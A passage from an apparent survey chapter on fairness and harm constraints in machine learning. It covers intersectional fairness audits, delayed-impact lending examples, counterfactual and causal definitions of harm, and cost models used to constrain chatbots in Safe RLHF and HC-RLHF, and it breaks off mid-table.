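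The obvious fix is to include the combinations in g. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d groups that share some set of them, so eighteen attributes give 262,144 groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that the data needed grows only in proportion to d, but computation is a greater difficulty. To find the group that a classifier treats worst, an auditor has to search for a rule based on the protected attributes that picks out a group receiving positive predictions unusually often or rarely. This search is itself a learning problem, and Kearns and colleagues prove that it is as hard as a standard learning problem that no fast method solves in every case.

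In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good answers to such problems. Kearns and colleagues used these methods to build an algorithm that works like a game between two players. One player proposes a classifier, the other looks for the group it treats most unfairly, and the first then adjusts the classifier before the process repeats. They tested the algorithm on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted combinations of eighteen protected attributes. It found classifiers that had approximately equal false positive rates across these groups and still made useful predictions.

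However, their measure gives less protection to small groups. It multiplies the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In the table, Black women are 20 points below the overall rate and make up a quarter of applicants, so the result is 0.05. If a group made up 1 per cent of applicants and received no loans at all, the result would be only 0.004. The weighting makes it possible to check so many groups with limited data, since the rate in a tiny group is hard to estimate from a small sample. A user who is worried about one small group should give it its own constraint and collect more data about it.

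The user also has to decide which groups to check. No imperfect classifier could be fair to every possible group, because one possible group is made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. And someone has to record who belongs to each group. Jacobs and Wallach recommend letting people report their own race and gender, and warn that inferring these from other data is likely to cause harm, even with good intentions.

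Combining results from different jobs can hide unfairness, just as combining groups can. Fortune (2026) reports on *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of more than four million job applications that an algorithm screened. Over a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. According to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a tool can pass an audit of its overall results while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. A separate constraint for each role would catch this, but many roles have few applicants, so the algorithm would return NSF more often.

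Some tests look at individuals rather than groups, and check whether a person's result would change if only a protected attribute, such as gender, were different. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that such tests can fail when attributes are linked. They imagine a country where only women may take three months' parental leave. If an employer refuses a bonus to every woman, a woman who took this leave can't prove discrimination by pointing to an otherwise identical man, because no such man can exist.

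Cooper and Bousdira propose examining the reasons for a decision instead. They look for the most general set of facts that is enough to settle the decision, considering only combinations of attributes that can occur. In this case, that set contains only the fact that she is a woman, so the decision is unfair. But if the employer instead refuses the bonus to anyone who took three months' leave, the reason is the leave, so the decision passes, although only women can lose the bonus. To catch this, the user would have to list parental leave as a protected attribute too, which is a judgement about what the employer may take into account.

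### Wrong assumptions about what people want

Every fairness measure involves an assumption about who benefits from a decision. Demographic parity treats a loan as equally valuable to everyone who gets one. Equal opportunity counts only loans to people who will repay. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that if a regulator makes the wrong assumption, a fairness constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect.

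In their main example, here with 300 applicants in each group, a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds.

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Loans without a constraint | Loans under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 75% | 200 | 200 |
| A | 100 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100% | 100 | about 86 |
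| B | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that everyone benefits equally from a loan. Group B is then worse off from the start, with half as many loans as group A. But the regulator requires equal opportunity, which compares how often people who will repay get loans in each group. In group A, 150 of the 175 people who will repay get loans, or 86 per cent. In group B, all 100 people who will repay get loans, so by this measure group A is disadvantaged.

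The lender can remove the gap by lending to the 100 riskier applicants in group A, which would lose 125 on average, or by refusing about 14 reliable applicants in group B, which would give up only 14 in profit. The lender chooses the second option because it loses less money. The model now satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but group B, which already had fewer loans, gets about 14 fewer than before.

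Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that if the regulator's assumption correctly identifies which group is worse off, the constraint cannot reduce that group's welfare, even if the assumption is wrong in other ways. This holds for a lender that maximises profit and knows everyone's chance of repaying, as long as loans do not on average harm the people who receive them. So the regulator does not need to know exactly how much each person values a loan. If its estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, it can be sure which group is worse off when one group's estimated welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's.

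The theorem rules out harm but does not guarantee any benefit. If the regulator in the example had required equal approval rates, the lender's cheapest response would have been to refuse 100 people in group A, while group B kept the same 100 loans. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

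Adding a second constraint, that group B's approval rate must not fall, would not fix the measure. The lender could refuse the same 14 reliable applicants and lend instead to 14 people who are certain to default. That would cost the lender about 43, much less than 125. It would satisfy both constraints, and the measure would count the bad loans as benefits. A better fix would be to ask applicants what a loan is worth to them, or find out what happens to them afterwards.

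### Effects that appear later

Liu and colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), studied how lending decisions change borrowers' later prospects. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues' summary, both demographic parity and equal opportunity can make a lender approve people who are likely to default. The defaults lower their group's average credit score, which makes it harder for its members to borrow in future.

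Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default will lend only to people whose chance of repayment is at least three quarters, so its loans raise scores on average.

In a group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 50 have a 55 per cent chance, and 30 have almost none. Without a constraint, the lender approves only the first 20, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. If the lender approves 70 per cent of a much larger group, demographic parity requires it to approve 70 per cent of this group too, which adds the 50 people with a 55 per cent chance. The approval rates are then equal, but the group's average score falls by 1.75 points instead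 of rising.

Lending to more people does not always have this effect. With the same numbers, someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying is slightly unprofitable for the lender today, but a loan would raise that person's score by 5 points on average. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, worked out when a fairer policy is better for both sides after people's scores have changed. One case is a policy that tries to help the worse-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Under such a policy, giving enough weight to fairness reduces the overall costs if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point would cost the lender less later if accepted than if rejected.

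However, a lender's results can also improve because its applicants' prospects get worse. A lender judged on accuracy does better when an applicant's chance of repaying falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, because that applicant becomes easier to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that applicants don't necessarily benefit when the lender does. To protect applicants, g has to measure what happens to them.

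Weber, Metevier and colleagues do this in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. Their measure is

g(θ) = τ − E[I | C].

The variable I is the delayed impact on a person, such as their savings rate two years after the lender's decision, and higher values are better. C selects the group to protect, and τ is the lowest average impact the user will accept. If τ is the group's average under the current model, a new model passes only if it leaves the group at least as well off as the current one does. The algorithm, ELF, estimates a new model's effects by reweighting records from the current one, as in the earlier insulin-dose example.

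The team tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifiers predicted whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care, on the premise that the prediction might affect how much help the person received. ELF had to keep the average delayed impact from falling for either Black or white youth, with δ = 0.1 for each group. In 500 trials with varying amounts of data, it never returned a model that broke either constraint. The other methods, which included Fairlearn and Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, always broke the constraint for Black youth and often or always broke the one for white youth.

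ELF's guarantee had some drawbacks. With 1,000 records, its models were 83 per cent accurate, compared with over 90 per cent for the other methods, though the difference shrank as the data grew. With 4,096 records, it returned a model 91 per cent of the time.

The comparison is weak evidence about real delayed effects, because Weber and colleagues simulated them. In the simulation, a positive prediction raised everyone's impact by the same amount, so preventing a group's average impact from falling only required preventing its rate of positive predictions from falling. The other methods violated this constraint, but they were not set up to enforce it. Still, the experiment shows that an algorithm can enforce such a constraint without a formula for how predictions affect people.

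Using this g with real effects requires following people for months or years after each decision. As with labelled outcomes, the records also don't include the effects of decisions that the old model never made. If a bank has never lent to people with low scores, it would have to lend to some of them at random to measure the effects, which would cost the bank money and might harm the borrowers.

The guarantee also assumes that the world has stayed the same since the bank collected the data. This is a strong assumption when effects take a long time to appear. If I is a savings rate after two years, even the newest usable records describe decisions from two years ago, and interest rates or the job market may have changed since. ELF also assumes that a prediction affects a person in the same way whichever model makes it. This assumption could be false if the value of the help depends on how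 many others receive it, as when a training course leads to a limited number of jobs.

### A fairness correction in eight settings

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla tested how well a common correction, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, works across different fields. It leaves a trained model unchanged but gives each group its own cutoff for a positive prediction. Narla applied it in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school records, consumer lending, agricultural lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. Two of the eight used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three types of model, making 21 combinations in total.

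One of the consumer lending models shows how passing a fairness measure can mislead. Before the correction, it labelled borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the share of borrowers given that label had risen from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income quarter, although only 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted. If the lender refused everyone with that label, it would treat poorer borrowers equally, but they would be much less likely to get a loan than before the correction.

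Part of this increase came from a second change, because the correction chose cutoffs that maximised balanced accuracy, whereas the original model used a standard cutoff. Narla did not test the two changes separately. A user could prevent this result by adding a constraint that limits the false positive rate in every group. The user would need no new data and would only have to decide what share of reliable borrowers the lender may wrongly refuse.

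Across the 21 combinations, the correction worked better where the original gap was large. It reduced the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points. Where the gap had been below 5 points, the correction widened it in 3 of 4 cases. These increases were small. The largest was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, far below the 10-point limit that researchers often use. They are a reason to check for a problem before correcting it, but they do not show serious harm.

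Most of the failures in the high-gap cases came from how the gap was measured. The study defined it as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups were. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could move a group's rate from 0 to 100 per cent. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the correction reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. Leaving out these groups makes the measure more reliable, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. Protecting them would require more data about them.

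The last failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. When the correction chose cutoffs using the model's training records, it widened the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose them using separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The random forest had almost memorised its training data, so cutoffs that looked fair there did not work on new students. Changing g would not have helped, but a Seldonian safety test on held-out data is designed to catch this kind of error.

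### Decisions outside the model

A fair model can also be part of an unfair process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. The stages included automated processing, staff decisions, candidates' data and employers' choices, and the audit found that unfairness could arise from how they interact. For example, if the software shortlists men and women at equal rates but employers then interview mostly men, a g that covers only the software will be zero.

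A user could instead define g by who finally gets the job. This would require records that follow each candidate through every stage, and the person responsible for g would need some control over every stage. Barcelona Activa lacked important information even about the software it used, both about how the software matched candidates to jobs and about its evaluation.

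## Harm as a comparison of outcomes

A formula for harm requires two judgements that data cannot supply: how good or bad each outcome is, and which baseline to compare it with. The baseline might be the current policy, a default action such as giving no treatment, or a level of wellbeing that a person can reasonably expect. People who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about whether an action did harm because they use different baselines.

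### No worse than the current policy

Thomas and colleagues used the current policy as the baseline in their insulin experiment. Their measure is

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ].

The history H records the patient's blood sugar at every minute of one day. The function r′ scores that day, with lower scores for worse days. The current policy is θ₀ and the proposed policy is θ, so g is above zero when the proposed policy makes the average day worse. If r′ is −1 for a day with an undesirable outcome and 0 for any other day, g is the difference in frequency that the labelling method uses.

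For diabetes, the team chose a graded score. Each minute with blood sugar below 108 milligrams per decilitre lowers the score in proportion to the square of the shortfall. One minute at 54, which is dangerously low, therefore counts as much as nine minutes at 90. But 90 is normal for a healthy person, so a policy could pass by reducing a patient's time at 90 while slightly increasing their time at 54.

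The policy is a formula for the insulin dose before a meal. It has two adjustable numbers, one for the size of the meal and one for how far blood sugar is above its target. A doctor sets a range for each number, and the algorithm searches for narrower ranges that suit the patient better. The patient was one simulated adult, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each day's settings were drawn at random from the doctor's ranges. The algorithm evaluated 27 narrower pairs of ranges and discarded those it could not show to be safe with δ = 0.05. It then chose the pair with the best estimated control of both high and low blood sugar.

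The comparison algorithm was the same except that it had no constraint, only an objective that penalised blood sugar lows twice as heavily as highs of the same size. It needed about 75 days of data before its risk of making low blood sugar more common fell below 5 per cent. The constrained algorithm, which used an approximate model of a similar patient to reduce noise, never made low blood sugar more common in any trial. It began to find new settings frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little extra delay. Without the patient model, it sometimes made low blood sugar more common, but in well under 5 per cent of trials.

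A baseline of "no worse than now" is less strict when current treatment is worse. The doctor's ranges included nearly ideal settings and others that caused frequent lows. θ₀ averages over all of them, so the bad settings made the constraint easier to satisfy. A careless doctor would therefore set a lower standard than a careful one. A fixed limit would avoid this, but if no policy could meet it, the algorithm would return NSF and leave the patient on the careless doctor's settings.

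Comparing averages also hides who gains and who loses. If a new policy prevents ten injuries and causes ten equally bad ones, g is zero. In the insulin experiment, the same patient has both the good days and the bad ones, but when a policy treats a whole population, the ten people it injures may be different from the ten it protects.

### Harm to people who would have been fine

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm person by person. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They make this precise with a causal model in which a person's outcome depends on the action, her circumstances and unobserved factors such as her genes. They work out what would have happened otherwise by changing the action in the model and keeping her circumstances and the unobserved factors the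 same.

For an action a, circumstances x and outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

ā is the default action, and the sum runs over each outcome y* that it might have produced for this person. The utility U measures how good an outcome is for her. The maximum keeps only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

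Suppose half of all untreated patients die of a disease, and a fifth die under each of two drugs. The mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If the allergy has nothing to do with whether a patient would have recovered untreated, the results are:

| Of 100 patients | Mild drug | Risky drug |
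|---|---|---|
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment, then the expected harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one. A user who sets g to the expected harm minus 0.05 would accept only the mild drug, whereas a measure based on death rates would be the same for both drugs.

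Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus the default action's expected utility. In the table, this difference is 30 for both drugs (30 − 0 and 40 − 10), so someone who only maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To give harm extra weight, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the user's "harm aversion". Each extra unit of harm must then be offset by at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

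This weight, λ, is as hard to choose as any other penalty. In one example, Alice's investment has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. If the assistant penalises variance, it never picks the certain $10, because that trade leaves the variance unchanged. If it penalises harm, it picks the certain $10 only when λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20. A limit on harm is easier to choose. If Alice accepts an expected harm of at most $10, then under the formula the assistant can multiply her investment by no more than about 2.2.

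### What a trial cannot observe

In the insulin experiment, we can estimate each of the two averages in g separately from data. But counterfactual harm depends on how a patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it, and we can't observe both in any trial because each patient either takes the drug or does not.

A trial can show that 50 per cent of patients live without a drug and that 20 per cent die with it. It cannot show how many patients belong to both groups, living if untreated and dying if treated. If nobody does, the drug kills no one who would have lived. If everyone who dies with the drug would have lived without it, the drug kills 20 per cent of all patients. Both possibilities fit the trial perfectly. In general, if a share p live untreated and a share q die treated, then

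max{0, p + q − 1} ≤ share killed by the drug ≤ min{p, q}.

A larger trial would give more precise estimates of p and q, but even with a million patients the range would still be 0 to 20 per cent. Autopsies would not narrow it either, because they might show that every death under the risky drug came from an allergic reaction, yet the disease might have killed all those patients anyway. The figure of 10 per cent depends on the assumption that the allergy and natural recovery are unrelated.

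More information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test could identify in advance the half who would recover untreated. A trial could then count the deaths in that half. None of that half would die under the mild drug, but 20 per cent of them, or 10 per cent of all patients, would die under the risky drug. A less accurate test would leave a range, but a smaller one.

When no such test exists, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the harm. A Seldonian algorithm could do this, since p and q are ordinary rates that it can estimate. The method is safe but strict. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the mild drug would fail because 20 per cent of its patients die, although it harms none of them.

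### Objectives that score only what happened

Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can rule out needless harm in every environment. An objective is factual if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, as nearly all objectives in machine learning do. Harm is needless if another action would do less harm and have at least as high an expected utility. The theorem assumes that the default action and at least two others are available, and that none of these is better than another whatever the outcomes. For any factual objective, there is then a change in how actions affect outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to needless harm, even if the algorithm trains again on new data.

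The two drugs show why if we compare this world with a second one where their effects are swapped, so that the mild drug kills 10 per cent of patients who would have lived and the risky drug kills none of them. The death rate is still 20 per cent for each drug, so the records look the same in both worlds. A factual objective must therefore rank the drugs in the same order in both. If it ranks one drug higher, maximising it leads to the more harmful choice in one of the worlds. If it ranks them equally, it allows the more harmful choice in either. The same applies to scores learned from human feedback if they depend only on what happened.

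The theorem shows that such a world exists, but not that anyone is likely to encounter it. Counterfactual harm is not a complete remedy either, because calculating it requires the right causal model. The two worlds produce identical data, so evidence for one model over the other has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the drugs work.

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a published model of how its dose affects symptoms. The baseline was a dose of zero. The most effective dose was 19.3 milligrams a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowered the recommended dose to 17.3. An even lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the drug's effect.

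The harm behind these percentages was small. With the parameters in the paper, the most effective dose has an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale and an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The lower dose therefore avoids less than 0.005 points of expected harm and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement. The utility covers only symptoms, so side effects do not count as harm. The model also assumes that a patient's individual variation would be the same with or without the drug, so the variation cancels out of the comparison. If it differed between doses, the expected harm would be larger. A standard trial could not check this assumption, for the reason given earlier.

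### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Some harms don't show up in a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. Yet the heart attack seems to have harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage.

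Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that can handle such cases. Instead of a default action, it uses a default utility, d, which is a level of wellbeing that depends on the situation. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The person's actual outcome is worse than d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

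Causation in H2 has three conditions of its own. The event and the outcome must both have happened (AC1). Replacing the event with the alternative must lead to the other outcome, if necessary with some other facts held as they actually were (AC2). The event must not include anything irrelevant (AC3).

AC2 resolves the cannonball case. The cannonball did not kill the man, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

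For "strict harm", Beckers and colleagues add a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. Suppose a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, and Bob has a minor injury. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him badly. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence. So if the default is being unhurt, the car harmed him, but the harm was not strict, because doing nothing would have been worse and H3 fails. Bob objects that the car should have warned him, because he could have steered around the obstacle in time. If he is right, adding a warning to the car's options makes the harm strict. Whether the harm is strict therefore depends on which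 options the modeller includes as well as on the default.

To say how much harm an action does, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use the formula

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}.

Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome in H2. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest value the formula gives. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the default is the customary tip of $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A customer who has only $5 and leaves $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have tipped the full $20. If she had $30, the same tip would cause a harm of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. A tip of $20 or more causes no harm, even if she could have given more.

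The choice of default can also change which option does the least harm. A medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure him, with a utility of 1, but has a 10 per cent chance of killing him, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the medicine and 0.05 for surgery. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.1 because it leaves out the limit set by the alternative outcome, but the ranking is the same.) If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and becomes the better choice.

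Adding up harm across people requires further choices. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. This brings a fairness requirement into the measure of harm, and as with other group measures, someone has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues also let the user reweight each probability to reflect how people react to risk. In their example, driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death, but most people prefer to go faster. Giving such small risks a weight of zero reproduces that preference. In a safety constraint, however, a weight of zero would remove rare deaths from g.

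### Omissions and failures to benefit

If a doctor withholds a drug that clinical guidelines require and the patient dies, most people would say the doctor did harm. If a passer-by who has no duty to the patient does nothing, most would say only that she failed to help. Neither person gives the drug, and the patient dies in both cases.

Richens and colleagues separate these cases by changing the default action. The doctor's default is giving the drug, so doing nothing has an expected harm above zero, while the passer-by's default is doing nothing, so her harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues change the default utility instead. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but merely fails to benefit him in a country where nobody expects one. Neither account has a rule for finding the right default, and both groups regard this flexibility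 as an advantage.

When several people are involved, a single default utility can make the wrong person's action count as harm. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice could give Bob a golf club but has no obligation to. Eve plans to rob Bob, but would not dare if he had the club. Alice keeps the club and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be better than being robbed. But then Alice also meets both conditions for harm, since Bob would have been better off if she had given him the club. With default actions, each person can have a separate baseline, so only Eve's action counts as harm.

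### Which facts to hold fixed

Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the user exclude some causal paths from the comparison. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. In the ordinary comparison, Alice does no harm, because Bob would have lost his property anyway. If the user excludes the effect of Alice's action on Eve, then Eve does not rob Bob even in the case where Alice doesn't, so Alice's robbery counts as harm.

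Excluding a path is not always appropriate. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. This case can have the same causal structure as one in which Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2. Richens and colleagues would exclude Eve's response when judging the theft, which makes the theft harmful, and include it when judging the shooting, which makes the shooting harmless overall. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives modellers too much freedom to get the result they prefer. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers make the same choice whenever they study the direct effect of a treatment. For a behavioural constraint, the user should at least choose the paths before seeing which models pass.

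The definition by Beckers and colleagues leaves less to the user, because AC2 allows any set of actual facts to be held fixed. Richens and colleagues argue that this classifies some harmless actions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Since the first sniper did not shoot, AC2 allows us to hold that fixed and imagine a rescue, in which case the soldier lives. Under the definition, the officer therefore caused his death and harmed him, although he would have died whatever the officer did. H3 does not prevent this result, because the alternative would have been equally bad, not worse.

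Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss a harm that someone else has repaired. If a thief takes money from Bob's account and a colleague replaces it, Bob ends up where he started. If the default is Bob's starting utility, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues can exclude the replacement and count the full amount stolen as harm.

### Three baselines for the same drugs

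The figures for the two drugs depend on the definition of harm. In the table below, the first two rows use counterfactual harm and the third uses the definition by Beckers and colleagues. All the figures are based on the assumption that natural recovery, resistance to the mild drug and allergy to the risky one are unrelated.

| Baseline | No drug | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no drug | 0% harmed | 0% | 10% |
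| Default action: mild drug | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Default utility: being cured | 46% | 16% | 20% |

In the third row, the risky drug harms everyone it kills, including the 10 per cent whom the disease would have killed anyway, which is another case of preemption. The mild drug harms 16 per cent because four fifths of the patients who die under it would have survived with the risky drug. Richens and colleagues think it is a mistake to count these deaths as harm, since the mild drug leaves nobody worse off than no treatment, and researchers normally judge a medicine against a placebo.

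Beckers and colleagues have the opposite complaint about the first row. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so avoiding harm would mean choosing no treatment over the risky drug, which saves 40 patients for every 10 it kills. This objection is strongest against minimising harm alone. The rule that Richens and colleagues propose also includes utility, and it ranks the risky drug above no treatment as long as λ is below 3. However, in the aripiprazole experiment they set λ to 10 and 100, and at either value the rule would leave patients untreated if the risky drug were the only one available.

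A Seldonian algorithm has a particular reason to use the first row because it must always be able to return NSF, which requires g(NSF) ≤ 0. If NSF means leaving patients untreated, the first row satisfies this requirement automatically. Under the third row, NSF harms 46 per cent of patients. With a tolerance of 18 per cent, the mild drug would be acceptable but NSF would not, so an algorithm with too little data to identify the mild drug would have no safe answer.

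### Computing harm

The definition by Beckers and colleagues also takes a lot of computation to apply. To check AC2, a program may have to try every set of facts it could hold fixed. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million sets, and with 40 about a trillion. *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding whether an event did harm is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. Calculating the amount of harm is similarly hard.

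Richens and colleagues object that this rules out most machine learning applications, including their own drug model, in which the dose and the symptoms can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to involve few variables, or enough symmetry to simplify the search. They add that the calculation becomes much easier if one holds no facts fixed and varies only the action. But that shortcut would again miss the harm in cases like the heart attack and the cannonball.

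### The dispute in medicine

A version of *Quantifying Harm* that Beckers and colleagues revised in 2026 connects this disagreement to a debate about how doctors should choose treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat when the treatment improves the average outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud agree with them. Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should also consider how many patients a treatment harms and how many it benefits. Their position suggests a rule of treating only if

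Pr(benefit) > (1 + λ) · Pr(harm).

When λ is zero, this is the standard rule. Beckers and colleagues point out that Mueller and Pearl take no treatment as the default, as Richens and colleagues do in their drug examples, so the same objections apply to both. They also argue that the standard rule has the usual weaknesses of maximising expected utility.

With a larger λ, the decision can depend on how many patients the drug kills who would have lived without it, which the trial cannot show. Suppose a doctor knows only that half of untreated patients die and a fifth of treated patients do, and uses λ = 2, so that each death the drug causes counts three times as much as each life it saves. If the drug kills 10 per cent of all patients, it must save 40 per cent to produce those death rates. The doctor should use it, because 40 is more than three times 10. If the drug kills 20 per cent, it must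 save 50 per cent, and the doctor should not use it, because 50 is less than three times 20.

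## Harm and bias scored by trained models

The measures described so far use quantities that a program can count or compute, such as repaid loans or minutes of low blood sugar. A chatbot produces free text, and nobody can write a formula that separates harmful paragraphs from harmless ones. People can usually tell them apart by reading, but the chatbot writes new text for every prompt and after every round of training, far more than people can label. Developers therefore train a second model on a sample of human judgements, and the user builds g from its scores. In work on language models, this second model is called a cost model.

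### From human judgements to a cost

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to write responses that this model scores highly. However, a single preference mixes helpfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, and also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators about helpfulness and harm separately.

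The annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harm judgements trained a cost model, C. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

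Pr(people judge y₁ more harmful) = σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two costs are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if the cost of y₁ is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts C to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a chatbot's responses, because its original goal, a cost of zero or less for every response, was hard to enforce over everything a chatbot might write. It applies the limit through a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically during training. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Annotators judged 53 per cent of its responses to the test prompts harmful, and 2.5 per cent after three rounds of annotation and training. The method does not guarantee that the average cost will stay within the limit on new prompts.

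### Adding a safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses the measure

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ.

Here x is a random prompt, y is the response of the chatbot θ, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. The algorithm trains a candidate under a stricter limit, then runs the usual safety test on held-out prompts. The safety test uses a t-test, so the guarantee is approximate. As printed, the algorithm mistakenly averages the raw costs without subtracting τ, so it would compare the average with zero even if the user had set τ to −12.

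If the algorithm returns NSF, the paper suggests that a user might go back to the base model. But that model may itself break the constraint. Alpaca-7B, for example, would be a poor fallback.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They checked the guarantee in 30 trials with the smallest model, using τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, and no trial returned a model with an average cost above zero. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 30 clean trials would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent, which is just enough to support δ = 0.1 but not δ = 0.05. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects an unsafe model.

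Another experiment used Llama 3.2-3B and lowered the threshold in steps. The table shows whether each method's model kept its average cost within the limit on a large held-out dataset.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
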